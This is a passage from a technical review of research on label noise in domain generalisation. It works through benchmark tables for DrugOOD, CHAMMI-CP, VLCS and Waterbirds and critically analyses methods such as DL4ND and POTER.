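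Even 3.2 points is a weak signal. V-REx penalises the variance of the losses across domains, which for two domains is the square of half the difference between them. If the error rate stands in for the loss, the penalty for a model that relies on the background in Waterbirds+ is about a tenth of the penalty for a model that relies on colour in ColoredMNIST. This convincingly explains why V-REx has no clear lead on the "+" datasets, but the explanation doesn't apply to plain Waterbirds. There the groups are the domains, so the background always indicates the right class in two of them and the wrong class in the other two, yet V-REx and IRM still fail to lead under noise.

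Qiao and Low suggest that spurious features may matter less in PACS and the other domain-shift datasets. Each training domain has its own spurious features, and a network that tried to use them all would have to learn several rules, which could be harder than learning the shape of the object. If so, adding domains should push even ERM towards invariant features. They do not test this hypothesis.

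### Choosing a model when the labels are noisy

All these scores depend on how Qiao and Low chose among the 20 hyperparameter settings. For domain shift, they used 20% of the test domain, with labels. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they used the standard validation sets, which come with group labels, and picked the training checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy. A developer without such data would have to choose using held-out ID data, whose labels may be as noisy as the training labels.

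Uniform noise makes this choice less precise but does not bias it. With two classes, a model whose true accuracy is a has an expected accuracy of

η + (1 − 2η)a

on the noisy validation labels. At 25% noise, models with true accuracies of 90% and 88% would appear to score 70% and 69%. The better model still comes out ahead on average, but its lead has halved. Telling the two apart as reliably as before takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many validation images, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% noise and four times as many at 25%. That is a serious problem for worst-group accuracy, where the group that matters may have only a hundred or so validation images.

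Memorising training label errors does not improve a model's score on such a validation set, because the errors in one set of uniformly noisy labels don't predict the errors in another. Structured noise is more dangerous because the validation labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels. If annotators regularly label blurred cats as dogs, a model that has learned the mistake can outscore one that recognises the cats. The original ColoredMNIST is an extreme case, where selecting models by their accuracy on the noisy ID labels favours the colour rule. Clean ID labels solve only part of the problem, because selecting on them still rewards ID accuracy, which is the wrong criterion under rank reversal.

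Selecting models with data from the test distribution should most help methods whose results vary most with their settings, such as IRM. Even with this help, IRM failed to match ERM on real photographs, so it is unlikely to do better for a developer who has only noisy ID data. However, 20 random settings may not include the narrow range in which such a method works. Qiao and Low concede that their GroupDRO scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are much lower than a reproducible earlier baseline, and suggest that how a developer selects models could matter more than the training method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had argued, when presenting DomainBed, that a DG method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

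### Whether added noise widens the level gap

The baseline scores in *Noise-Aware Generalization* can show how noise affects the level gap, unlike Qiao and Low's results, which do not include ID accuracy for the domain-shift datasets. The noise in these baseline experiments flips labels between classes that people might confuse, such as pencils and pens, couches and chairs, or coyotes and raccoons. Each cell gives ID accuracy, OOD accuracy and, in brackets, the level gap in points.

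| Dataset and method | No added noise | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, ERM | 80.6 / 65.6 (15.0) | 71.9 / 59.6 (12.3) | 57.8 / 46.6 (11.2) |
| OfficeHome, SAGM | 83.4 / 69.1 (14.3) | 76.7 / 64.0 (12.7) | 62.0 / 52.0 (10.0) |
| OfficeHome, ERM++ | 85.1 / 71.7 (13.4) | 78.5 / 65.8 (12.7) | 63.1 / 52.3 (10.8) |
| TerraIncognita, ERM | 84.1 / 46.3 (37.8) | Not reported | 53.0 / 33.8 (19.2) |
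| TerraIncognita, SAGM | 86.7 / 51.3 (35.4) | 78.2 / 40.4 (37.8) | 56.4 / 30.9 (25.5) |
| TerraIncognita, ERM++ | 85.9 / 47.5 (38.4) | 75.9 / 45.0 (30.9) | 56.1 / 30.6 (25.5) |

In this table, the gap shrinks as noise increases, except for SAGM on TerraIncognita, where it widens by 2.4 points at 20% noise before falling.

Noise in the ID test labels would also shrink the gap, because correct answers would count as errors in the ID score. The paper doesn't state whether those labels were clean, but its results imply that they were. On OfficeHome, ERM combined with the paper's relabelling method reaches 80.2% ID accuracy at 20% noise, compared with 80.6% at no added noise. If a fifth of the test labels were wrong, a model that good would score only about 64%. On RotatedMNIST, a set of rotated digits, the same method reaches 98.1% ID accuracy although about 24% of the original training labels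 were wrong.

The gap narrows because accuracy falls on both test sets, not because the model is robust to noise. At 40% noise, SAGM's gap on OfficeHome falls from 14.3 to 10.0 points, while its OOD accuracy falls from 69.1% to 52.0%. It keeps 74% of its original ID accuracy and 75% of its original OOD accuracy, and when two scores shrink by the same proportion, the difference between them does too. A model that guessed at random on both test sets would have no gap. On TerraIncognita, SAGM keeps 65% of its ID accuracy but only 60% of its OOD accuracy, so the noise does proportionally more damage OOD, yet the gap still narrows by almost ten points.

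Effective robustness can mislead in the same way. If we assume a probit line of slope 1 through SAGM's noise-free scores on OfficeHome, a model with 62.0% ID accuracy should score 43.4% OOD. The model trained with 40% noise has that ID accuracy but scores 52.0% OOD, 8.6 points above the line, although it is much worse than the noise-free model on both test sets. Mixing a good model's answers with random guesses has a similar effect.

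The level gap also cannot be used to test for rank reversal, which concerns the order of several models at the same noise rate. Comparing the three methods provides a small check. Without added noise, they rank in the same order ID and OOD on both datasets, and on OfficeHome they still do at 20% and 40% noise. On TerraIncognita at 20% noise, SAGM leads ERM++ by 2.3 points ID but trails it by 4.6 OOD. At 40% noise, ERM has the lowest ID accuracy of the three but the highest OOD accuracy, about three points above the others, although both beat it without added noise. SAGM and ERM++ also rank differently ID and OOD on DomainNet, a larger collection of images in several styles. At 40% noise, SAGM scores 43.6% ID and 26.9% OOD there, while ERM++ scores 42.4% and 28.9%.

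That pattern fits Sanyal and colleagues' claim that noise can reverse the ranking, but the evidence is weak. Three methods give only three pairs to compare, the tables don't include the spread across runs, and the methods differ in much more than how closely they fit wrong labels. A proper test would be to train many versions of one model at each noise rate and plot their ID and OOD accuracies, as Sanyal and colleagues did with satellite images.

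## Benchmarks whose label errors arose naturally

Qiao and Low chose the noise rates in their experiments and flipped labels at random. In other benchmarks, the errors are already in the data and come from imprecise measurements, incomplete annotation or labels that record something the image doesn't show. These errors tend to cluster in particular experiments, image collections or classes, so a change of domain can also change the noise.

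### Drug-binding measurements

Drug developers use classifiers to predict which small molecules will bind strongly to a protein, so they can test fewer in the laboratory. *DrugOOD* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides a benchmark for this task built from ChEMBL, a public database of measurements taken mainly from medicinal chemistry journals.

The labels are unreliable because experiments differ in precision, people copy units wrongly, and some records give only a limit instead of a value. A common measurement is the IC50, the concentration of a molecule that halves a protein's activity, so a low value means a strong effect. DrugOOD shifts values recorded as limits by a factor of ten. For example, a record of "more than 3 micromolar" becomes 30, so if molecules below 10 count as active, this one is labelled inactive even though its true value could be 5.

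Ji and colleagues used four filters to define three noise levels. An assay is one laboratory experiment, usually on many molecules.

| Filter | Core | Refined | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules per assay | 50–3,000 | 32–5,000 | 10–5,000 |
| Confidence score for the assay's target | At least 9 | At least 3 | Any |
| Type of target | Single protein | Single protein, protein complex or protein family | Any |
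| Form of the recorded value | Exact or approximate | Also "at least" and "at most" | Also "more than" and "less than" |

These filters select for conditions that make errors more or less likely, without measuring how many there are, so the noise rate η is unknown at all three levels.

The benchmark's 96 datasets combine the noise levels with four types of measurement, two tasks and several kinds of shift. In the first task, the model receives only the molecule, and the test molecules come from new assays, have new scaffolds (core structures) or differ in size. In the second, the model also receives the protein's amino-acid sequence, so the test data can also contain new proteins or new protein families.

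To make the shifts large, Ji and colleagues sorted the domains and put opposite ends of the order in the training and OOD test sets. When the domains are assays, the largest go into training and the smallest into the OOD test set. Large assays often come from high-throughput screens, which they describe as very noisy, so the training labels may be less reliable than the OOD test labels even within one noise level.

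The table gives ERM's AUROC on the IC50 data, with the ID score before the OOD score in each cell. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, so guessing scores 50%.

| Shift | Core | Refined | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| New assays | 89.6 / 72.0% | 89.3 / 72.7% | 85.2 / 69.9% |
| New scaffolds | 87.2 / 69.5% | 86.2 / 70.5% | 85.2 / 67.6% |
| Different molecule sizes | 92.4 / 67.5% | 91.3 / 68.7% | 89.8 / 66.1% |
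| New proteins | 90.7 / 68.9% | 86.9 / 69.5% | 85.3 / 68.5% |
| New protein families | 89.9 / 72.2% | 86.4 / 70.6% | 79.2 / 68.6% |

Molecule size produces the largest gaps, of 23 to 25 points. For new protein families, the gap narrows from 17.7 points at the core level to 10.6 at the general level, but only because ID AUROC falls by almost 11 points while OOD AUROC falls by less than four. The scores date from January 2022, and the molecule-only models were trained from scratch, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can achieve.

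Ji and colleagues compared ERM with IRM, Mixup, GroupDRO, Deep CORAL (a neural-network version of CORAL) and DANN, which trains a network to produce features that don't reveal the domain. None clearly improved on ERM. On the core data with new assays, the six OOD scores range from 69.2% for IRM to 72.0% for ERM. With different molecule sizes, IRM scores 57.0%, Deep CORAL 57.3%, GroupDRO 60.9% and DANN 63.5%, compared with 67.5% for ERM. These methods also do badly ID, where IRM reaches 69.8% and ERM 92.4%, so they seem to have trouble learning the task at all.

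One explanation in the paper is that these methods need many examples per domain. That fits the scaffold data, which have fewer than three molecules per scaffold on average, but the size data have about 380 per domain. If the explanation were right, Deep CORAL should trail ERM by more on new scaffolds than on different sizes, but it trails by one point OOD on new scaffolds and by ten on different sizes.

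Among the six methods, those with higher ID scores tend to do better on new assays. The correlation between ID and OOD AUROC is 0.95 at the core level, 0.96 at the refined level and 0.87 at the general level. Six methods are a small sample, but there is no sign that natural noise reverses the ranking on these data.

### More noise and more data at the same time

The looser filters admit more errors but also more molecules. The molecule-only IC50 data grow from 95,236 examples at the core level to 266,522 at the refined level and 568,556 at the general level. ERM's OOD AUROC rises by 0.7 to 1.3 points from core to refined on all three molecule-only shifts, then falls by 2.7 to 2.9 points from refined to general. ID AUROC falls at both steps.

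Ji and colleagues suggest that noisy data harm the model but also provide extra information that helps it generalise. This is plausible, but noise and dataset size increase together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The small rise from core to refined could reflect a large benefit from extra data, mostly offset by harm from noise, or a small benefit with almost no harm. Training on 95,236 molecules from each level and testing every model on the same core test set would give a clearer comparison.

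The test sets are a further complication, because each noise level has its own, along with its own threshold between active and inactive molecules. Suppose a share α of the molecules labelled active are really inactive, a share β of those labelled inactive are really active, and the errors are unrelated to the model's scores. A true AUROC of A then appears as

0.5 + (1 − α − β)(A − 0.5)

If both shares are 6%, an OOD AUROC of 72.7% is measured as 70.0%, and an ID AUROC of 89.3% is measured as 84.6%. The general-level scores on new assays are 69.9% OOD and 85.2% ID. So a modest increase in test errors could account for nearly all of the fall from refined to general on this shift, even if the noisier training labels did no harm.

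Whether the gap shrinks or grows also depends on how it is measured. On new assays, ERM's AUROC gap shrinks from 17.6 points at the core level to 15.3 at the general level, while its level gap in accuracy grows from 7.2 to 17.4 points.

Class balance is a likely reason for the disagreement. On the general OOD test set, the six methods have accuracies between 70.7% and 71.9%, although their AUROC ranges from 65.1% to 69.9%. This would happen if they mostly predicted the more common class. Accuracy would then depend mainly on that class's share of each test set, while AUROC doesn't depend on class proportions. The widening level gap is therefore weak evidence that noise makes models less robust to the shift.

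### Treated cells that look untreated

*CHAMMI* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2023) combines microscope images of single cells from three sources. One part, CHAMMI-CP, comes from Cell Painting, a technique that stains several cell structures so that biologists can see how a compound has changed them.

The labels in CHAMMI-CP are unreliable because they record the treatment each cell received, and some treated cells look just like those in the control group (Wang and Plummer, 2023, *LNL+K*). In the larger screen behind such datasets, about 1,300 of 1,500 treatments left cells very similar to the controls. Wang and Plummer say that more than half the labels in this kind of data can be wrong, but they give no rate for CHAMMI-CP itself. Their version of the dataset has 36,360 training images in four classes: control, weak treatment, medium treatment and strong treatment.

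These labels can be accurate records of the experiment and are wrong only as descriptions of the treatment's effect. The errors run in one direction because a cell that shows no effect can carry a treatment label, while the control class is clean.

Chen and colleagues test generalisation to new plates (the trays that hold the cells), to a new source dataset and to new compounds. *Noise-Aware Generalization* divides the data into domains that are nearly repeats of one experiment on the same equipment, and holds out each in turn, as DomainBed does. It describes these domains as more alike than those of VLCS, yet ERM's accuracy drops from 77.1% ID to 42.5% OOD on CHAMMI-CP, and only from 88.5% to 84.6% on VLCS. A small change in staining may matter a lot when the treatment's effect is faint.

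ERM's ID accuracy is surprisingly high for such noisy labels. Suppose the four classes were equally common and half the treated cells looked exactly like controls. A classifier that relied only on visible treatment effects would do best to label every cell that looked unaffected as a control. It would be right on every control and half the treated cells, for an accuracy of 62.5%, almost 15 points below ERM's.

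The noise may be lower than this, or the classes may be unequal. But the network may also have learned technical traces of the experiment, such as slight differences in staining, that happen to coincide with each treatment. Chen and colleagues warn that models specific to one microscopy set-up risk learning spurious correlations. Treated cells with no visible effect would make this more likely, since a network can fit their labels only by using something else. Learning such traces would also explain the 35-point gap, because they would change in a new experiment, but accuracy scores alone can't confirm that this happened.

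The next table gives ID and OOD accuracy for ERM and nine DG methods. Of the methods not yet described, SWAD averages a network's weights over many training steps, MIRO keeps its features close to those of the pretrained network, and DISAM keeps the losses of different domains similar while searching for flat regions of the loss.

| Method | CHAMMI-CP ID | CHAMMI-CP OOD | VLCS ID | VLCS OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
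| SAGM with SWAD | 78.3% | 41.5% | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| ERM | 77.1% | 42.5% | 88.5% | 84.6% |
| SAGM | 77.1% | 41.2% | 91.0% | 87.2% |
| V-REx | 74.8% | 44.8% | 89.0% | 84.4% |
| SWAD | 73.9% | 43.7% | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Fishr | 73.9% | 44.0% | 88.9% | 85.8% |
| ERM++ | 72.5% | 44.6% | 90.9% | 86.6% |
| DISAM | 72.4% | 44.8% | 89.6% | 84.9% |
| MIRO with SWAD | 67.3% | 45.8% | 88.9% | 83.7% |
| MIRO | 65.5% | 46.6% | 88.9% | 83.8% |

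SAGM with SWAD has the highest ID accuracy on both datasets. It also has the highest OOD accuracy on VLCS, but on CHAMMI-CP only SAGM without SWAD has lower OOD accuracy. On CHAMMI-CP, MIRO has the lowest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy. Across the ten methods, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is −0.91 on CHAMMI-CP and +0.89 on VLCS.

This looks like the rank reversal that Sanyal and colleagues produced with artificial errors, but here the errors are natural. MIRO's result would also make sense if the other methods were learning traces of particular experiments, because MIRO stays close to the pretrained features, which would limit such learning.

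The evidence that label noise is the cause is much weaker. CHAMMI-CP and VLCS differ in images, classes and shifts as well as noise, and the experiments used a different network for each. The OOD scores on CHAMMI-CP span only 5.4 points, and the published table doesn't show how much they vary between runs. *Noise-Aware Generalization* tests five noisy-label methods on the same data. Adding four of them leaves the correlation at −0.81, but adding the fifth, DISC, removes it. DISC scores only 43.3% ID and 41.3% OOD, so its training probably failed.

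The reversal affects which method to recommend. *Noise-Aware Generalization* also reports the average of ID and OOD accuracy, which is higher for SAGM with SWAD (59.9%) than for MIRO (56.0%). But a laboratory that planned to use the classifier only on new experiments would do better with MIRO.

### Incomplete labels in VLCS and PACS

VLCS is also less clean than its high scores suggest. *Noise-Aware Generalization* lists the number of noisy images per class in VLCS's four collections, and the totals are as follows.

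| Collection | Images | Noisy images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 1,415 | 1 | 0.1% |
| LabelMe | 2,659 | 1,589 | 60% |
| SUN09 | 3,286 | 1,402 | 43% |
| VOC2007 | 3,376 | 479 | 14% |

Notes beside the counts, such as "very small person figures", suggest that someone checked the images by hand, but they give no rule for what counts as noisy. The main problem is that an image has one label but shows several kinds of object. In LabelMe, 924 of the 1,238 "person" images count as noisy, and more than 80% of those also contain cars, which makes the label "person" incomplete but not false.

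The accuracy figures support this reading. About 32% of VLCS images count as noisy. If those labels were all wrong, a model that always recognised the true class would score about 68%. ERM scores 88.5% ID, so if the ID test images have a similar share of noise, it must reproduce the recorded label on well over half of the noisy ones. Many of these labels are evidently predictable from the image, perhaps because each collection follows its own convention for which object to name. The 32% is therefore not comparable with an injected noise rate of 32%.

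*Noise-Aware Generalization* reports that an inspection of PACS found the same type of noise, but it gives no counts. On PACS, SAGM reaches 96.3% accuracy ID and 85.3% OOD, and ERM++ reaches 96.7% and 89.2%. With ID accuracy that high, label errors that a network can't predict should affect no more than 3% or 4% of the ID test images. The 10% and 25% noise in Qiao and Low's experiments was added to the noise already in both datasets.

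Label noise in VLCS varies by domain. When Caltech is the test domain, a model trains on the three noisier collections and is tested on almost clean labels. When LabelMe is the test domain, the training labels are cleaner, but 60% of the test images count as noisy. The usual average over the four test domains combines these opposite situations. Experiments that inject the same noise rate into every domain don't reproduce this variation, and doing so would require error counts from real data.

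The effect of natural label errors is hard to measure because there is no clean copy of the data. When researchers inject the errors themselves, they can train the same network on the same images with and without the errors, so any difference comes from the errors. For the benchmarks in this section, they would first have to correct the labels. Several annotators could list every object in the VLCS photographs, and chemists could repeat some of the ChEMBL measurements. CHAMMI-CP would be harder to correct, because even an expert may be unable to tell from an image whether a treatment had no effect on a cell or an effect too subtle to see.

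## The view that mislabelled and shifted examples must be told apart

Correcting labels by hand is slow, so many training methods try to detect wrong labels automatically. Most treat a high loss as a sign of a wrong label, but a correctly labelled example that looks unlike the rest of the training data also has a high loss. *Noise-Aware Generalization* illustrates this with three pictures labelled "dog". The network gives the label a probability of 99% for an ordinary dog (a loss of 0.01), 51% for an unusual dog (a loss of 0.67), and 52% for a picture that isn't a dog (a loss of 0.65). A rule based on loss would discard the unusual dog before the mislabelled picture.

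### Opposite uses of high loss

Co-Teaching and many other noisy-label methods discard, relabel or downweight high-loss examples. Methods against spurious features often give these examples more weight. Just Train Twice (JTT), for example, trains a network by ERM, adds extra copies of the training examples it got wrong, and trains a second network on the enlarged set. The idea is that a network relying on a spurious feature will mostly get minority examples wrong.

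The Waterbirds dataset illustrates how label noise makes both rules fail. In its training set, 240 of the 4,795 images show a bird against the unexpected background. The table shows which images a network that had learned only the background would get "wrong" under uniform noise.

| Noise rate | Majority images with wrong labels | Minority images with right labels | Mislabelled share of the errors |
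|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 240 | 0% |
| 10% | 456 | 216 | 68% |
| 20% | 911 | 192 | 83% |
| 30% | 1,367 | 168 | 89% |

At 10% noise, JTT would copy about twice as many mislabelled examples as useful minority examples, while a noisy-label method that treated high loss as a sign of a wrong label would discard 90% of the minority images. Neither method would detect the other 24 minority images, which have a low loss because their wrong labels match the background.

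JTT's published scores fit this account. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 84.6% with clean labels to 56.5% at 10% noise and 6.0% at 20%, according to figures that Jo and colleagues took from an earlier paper. Accuracy can fall far below 50% because copying mislabelled images can make them the majority of their group. If a fifth of the group's labels are wrong, this happens once each mislabelled image is counted more than four times. SELF, which selects examples that are misclassified or on which models disagree and then retrains only the network's last layer, scores 14.7% at 20% noise.

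### UNICON on VLCS

UNICON is a noisy-label method that keeps the labels closest to its networks' predictions and treats the remaining images as unlabelled. When *Noise-Aware Generalization* applied it to VLCS, most of the images it classified as clean came from LabelMe, and it classified most of SUN09 as noise. The paper concludes that UNICON misclassifies images from hard-to-learn domains as mislabelled.

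But LabelMe has a larger share of noisy images than SUN09, so UNICON's selection doesn't follow the noise. Difficulty may not be the only reason, since LabelMe's incomplete labels could be easy to predict. Selecting by low loss works better on the images labelled "person" in the same data. Choosing a small share of these images by low loss favours VOC2007, where only 61 of 1,499 are noisy. This gave better accuracy on Caltech, the test domain, than a larger selection that was better balanced across domains.

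Adding UNICON to SAGM with SWAD, the strongest DG combination on VLCS, lowers OOD accuracy from 87.7% to 82.8%. When UNICON is constrained to relabel the same share of every domain, OOD accuracy recovers to 86.8%. On CHAMMI-CP, this balanced version raises OOD accuracy from 41.5% to 46.3%. Uneven treatment of the domains seems to cause much of the problem, and a developer who knows the domains can reduce it without a new method.

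### The cost of leaving out doubtful examples

A cautious developer might drop every example that could be mislabelled or merely unusual. *Noise-Aware Generalization* examined this option on RotatedMNIST, using digits rotated by 0°, 15°, 30° and 45° as four domains. It flipped 30% of the labels within four pairs of similar digits, such as 1 and 7, then averaged a trained network's features for each digit at each angle. Ideally, the average for a digit at one angle would be closer to the same digit at another angle than to a different digit at the same angle.

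The two sets of distances overlapped substantially when the averages included all images, but separated when they included only images with a low loss early in training, before the network had begun to memorise. The paper also fitted a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on certain training examples, called support vectors. Over 20% of these lay in the overlap, so dropping the images there would change the boundary. The paper doesn't give what share of all images lay in the overlap, which makes it hard to judge whether support vectors are especially common there.

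### How DL4ND relabels examples

Domain Labels for Noise Detection (DL4ND), the method that *Noise-Aware Generalization* proposes, uses low-loss averages to correct doubtful labels:

1. Train the network briefly, by ERM or a DG method, and pause before it starts to memorise wrong labels.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the training losses. Treat the labels in the low-loss cluster as correct and keep them fixed.
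3. Average the features of these low-loss images separately for each class in each domain.
4. Compare each high-loss image with the averages from every domain except its own, and give it the class of the nearest one. Then resume training.

For an image x from domain i, the new label is the class c in the pair (c, j) that minimises

d(f(x), ḡ_{c,j}), with j ≠ i

where f(x) is the image's feature vector, ḡ_{c,j} is the average for class c in domain j, and d is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two vectors.

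Excluding the image's own domain is meant to keep spurious features out of the comparison. Suppose a photograph of a tawny dog has the label "lion". Most photographed lions are tawny, so the dog may lie close to the average photographed lion. Pencil sketches have no colour, so a comparison with sketched dogs and lions has to rely more on shape. A genuine lion with a high loss should lie closest to other lions and so keep its label.

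This works only if the spurious feature changes between domains. If lions were tawny and dogs grey in every domain, looking at other domains would not help. DL4ND also treats every low-loss label as correct, so it would keep a wrong label that matches the spurious feature, as with the 24 images in the Waterbirds example.

### Gains and losses with DL4ND

On RotatedMNIST, DL4ND raised the share of correct training labels to 98.1%. A baseline that compared images within their own domain, using averages over all images, left that share at 75.7%, about where it had started. OOD accuracy was 97.8% with DL4ND and 87.9% with the baseline.

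Photographs are harder. The table shows how many points DL4ND added to ID and OOD accuracy, in that order, when noise swaps labels between similar classes.

| Dataset and noise rate | Added to ERM | Added to SAGM | Added to ERM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, 20% | +8.3 / +5.1 | +4.7 / +2.6 | −1.9 / +2.8 |
| OfficeHome, 40% | +10.6 / +7.5 | +7.3 / +3.0 | −0.4 / +4.1 |
| TerraIncognita, 20% | Not reported | −1.1 / +3.1 | −2.9 / −1.8 |
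| TerraIncognita, 40% | +3.3 / +3.4 | +2.3 / +1.9 | +0.9 / +6.9 |
| DomainNet, 40% | Not reported | +9.2 / +8.7 | +8.7 / +7.3 |

OOD accuracy rises in 12 of the 13 comparisons, although ID accuracy falls in four. The largest OOD gains, 9 to 12 points, occur with 60% uniform noise on OfficeHome.

Some of the gains depend on the length of the warm-up before the pause. SAGM's 3.1-point OOD gain on TerraIncognita comes from a warm-up of 1,200 steps. With 1,000 or 1,500 steps, the gain is at most one point. On PACS with no added noise, a warm-up of 300 steps doesn't improve SAGM's OOD accuracy, while 600 and 1,000 steps each improve it by more than three points.

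Results are more mixed on datasets with natural label errors. On VLCS, DL4ND alone reaches 86.8% OOD accuracy, which is 2.2 points above ERM but slightly below SAGM, a method that doesn't try to find wrong labels. On CHAMMI-CP, the best combination, DL4ND with SAGM and SWAD, reaches 47.3% OOD accuracy, only 0.7 points above MIRO, which has no noise detection. The benefit is clearer in ID accuracy, where the combination leads MIRO by 11.1 points, so a laboratory gives up much less accuracy on familiar experiments to do well on new ones.

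### Which parts of DL4ND matter

The paper also reports ID and OOD accuracies for DL4ND with one part removed at a time, using SAGM with SWAD as the base method.

| Version | VLCS | CHAMMI-CP |
|---|---|---|
| Full DL4ND | 91.9 / 88.6% | 76.6 / 47.3% |
| Removes doubtful images instead of relabelling them | 88.5 / 87.2% | 70.9 / 47.2% |
| Compares images within their own domain | 88.6 / 87.8% | 68.5 / 49.0% |
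| Averages all images, not only those with low loss | 88.2 / 87.0% | 73.6 / 45.8% |

Every part of the method improves the mean of ID and OOD accuracy, the measure the paper uses. OOD accuracy alone gives less support to the central idea. On CHAMMI-CP, comparing images within their own domain gives OOD accuracy 1.7 points higher than comparing them across domains, and 3.0 points higher when the base method is ERM++. Removing doubtful images barely lowers OOD accuracy on that dataset, which weakens the argument from the support vectors.

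Relabelling precision gives more direct evidence that comparing across domains corrects labels better. On TerraIncognita at 40% noise, the comparison raises precision from 64.3% to 74.3%, though about a quarter of the new labels are still wrong.

### How POTER weights examples

Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, compares training images with a small validation set that has trustworthy class and group labels. It does not use the loss, and it needs no group labels for the training images.

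POTER first builds a reference set from the validation images, usually from the minority groups. It then takes features from a pretrained network that has not been trained on the noisy labels, and works out the cheapest way to turn the training set into the reference set. Within each recorded class, every training image i starts with an equal share of the weight and every reference image j must receive an equal share. Moving weight from i to j costs the squared distance C_ij between their features. If π_ij is the amount moved, the cheapest plan minimises

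Σ π_ij C_ij

This is called optimal transport. POTER uses only one by-product of the solution, f_i, which measures how fast the total cost would rise if training image i had slightly more weight. It is high for images unlike the reference set, and for kinds of image that the training set already has too many of. The image's training weight is then

w_i = exp(−f_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(−f_j/τ)

A smaller τ makes the weights more uneven. POTER gives each class the same total weight, caps the largest weights, and then trains a network once by ERM, drawing images in proportion to their weights.

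Distance to the nearest reference image is simpler to measure but doesn't account for overrepresentation. Suppose 90 training images match reference image A exactly, 10 match reference image B, and the transport cost between A and B is 1. All 100 images are at distance zero from their nearest reference image. But optimal transport must send half the weight to each reference image, so the weight of 40 images has to move from A to B. This makes f higher by 1 at A than at B, and with τ = 0.5 each image at B gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight as one at A. On Waterbirds, replacing optimal transport with distances to nearby reference images lowered worst-group accuracy from 90.9% to 76.7%.

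The same rule can downweight wrong labels. POTER compares a landbird mislabelled "waterbird" with the reference waterbirds and gives it little weight if its features differ from theirs. An ordinary waterbird on water also gets less weight when the reference waterbirds are on land. With no added noise, waterbirds on land get 10.2 times the average weight, and waterbirds on water get 1.9 times.

### Worst-group accuracy under uniform noise

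Jo and colleagues compared POTER with several other methods. AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples. END uses a model's uncertainty to choose which examples to repeat. KNN-RAD corrects each training label using the most similar training examples, then retrains the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy at three rates of uniform noise.

| Method | Waterbirds, 0 | Waterbirds, 10% | Waterbirds, 30% | CelebA, 0 | CelebA, 10% | CelebA, 30% |
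|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 66.9% | 54.8% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 69.4% | 58.8% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 80.0% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 87.6% | 78.2% |

POTER scores best wherever there is noise, but its lead over END shrinks as the noise increases. At 30% noise on CelebA, they differ by only 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs. POTER's main advantage over END is that it performs much better when the labels are clean.

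On CivilComments, POTER, KNN-RAD and AFR all score about 63% at 30% noise. Jo and colleagues suggest that the main problem there is that toxic comments are rare, which AFR already corrects for by balancing the two classes.

For these uniform-noise tests, the reference set contained equal numbers of majority and minority images in each class, rather than only minority images. A developer who didn't know how the errors were distributed would have to try both versions on the validation set.

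### Noise concentrated in minority groups

Jo and colleagues then added label noise only to the minority groups, which are the two groups with unexpected backgrounds in Waterbirds and blond men in CelebA. The noise rates in the table apply within those groups.

| Noise rate | KNN-RAD, Waterbirds | POTER, Waterbirds | KNN-RAD, CelebA | POTER, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
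| 20% | 77.5% | 89.0% | 76.9% | 88.0% |
| 30% | 72.6% | 86.4% | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| 40% | 52.9% | 84.8% | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 17.9% | 82.4% | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| 60% | 7.5% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 84.8% |

KNN-RAD's performance drops sharply on Waterbirds even though few labels are wrong. A 60% noise rate in the minority groups mislabels about 144 Waterbirds images, or 3% of the training set, and about 832 CelebA images, or 0.5%.

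KNN-RAD probably fails because it relies on neighbours that share the same errors. Suppose it corrected a label by a majority vote of 15 neighbours, all from the same group. The vote would be right about 95% of the time at 30% noise, but only 21% of the time at 60% noise, where it would turn many correct labels into wrong ones. In practice, a waterbird on land may also have many landbirds on land among its neighbours. Their correct labels would outvote the waterbird's own, which would explain why KNN-RAD fails before the noise rate reaches 50%.

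POTER can avoid this because its reference images have clean labels. The advantage is large on Waterbirds, where the reference set contains 599 minority images and the training set only 240. A developer with that many clean minority images could also retrain a network's last layer on them. Jo and colleagues' comparisons under noise don't include this simple alternative, so it is unclear how much of POTER's robustness comes from optimal transport and how much from the clean images.

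POTER tolerates a poorer reference set. With about 60 reference images instead of 599, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 89.8%, though settings were still chosen using the full validation set. With 30% of the reference labels flipped, accuracy is 82.5%, even though about 60% of the reference images labelled "waterbird" are then landbirds. Without group labels, it is 89.3%, helped by a validation set that shows each kind of bird about equally often on land and water. These tests added no noise to the training labels, so they don't cover the case where both training and reference labels are noisy.

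### Class names and intermediate layers as references

*A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses class names as a fixed reference. The method starts from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class. During training, it projects an image's features into the same space and measures their cosine similarity s to the phrase for the recorded label. The image's weight is proportional to exp(τs). With τ = 10, the best value tested, an image with a similarity of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. A further term in the loss pulls each image's features towards the phrase for its recorded label.

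At 25% uniform noise, the method scores 82.1% OOD on PACS, 76.1% on VLCS and 65.2% on OfficeHome. These are 6.9, 4.2 and 7.7 points above Mixup, the strongest competitor in the paper. The gain is largest on SVIRO, a set of synthetic pictures of car seats, where accuracy rises from 83.3% to 93.9%. Dai and colleagues attribute this gain to the dataset's detailed class names.

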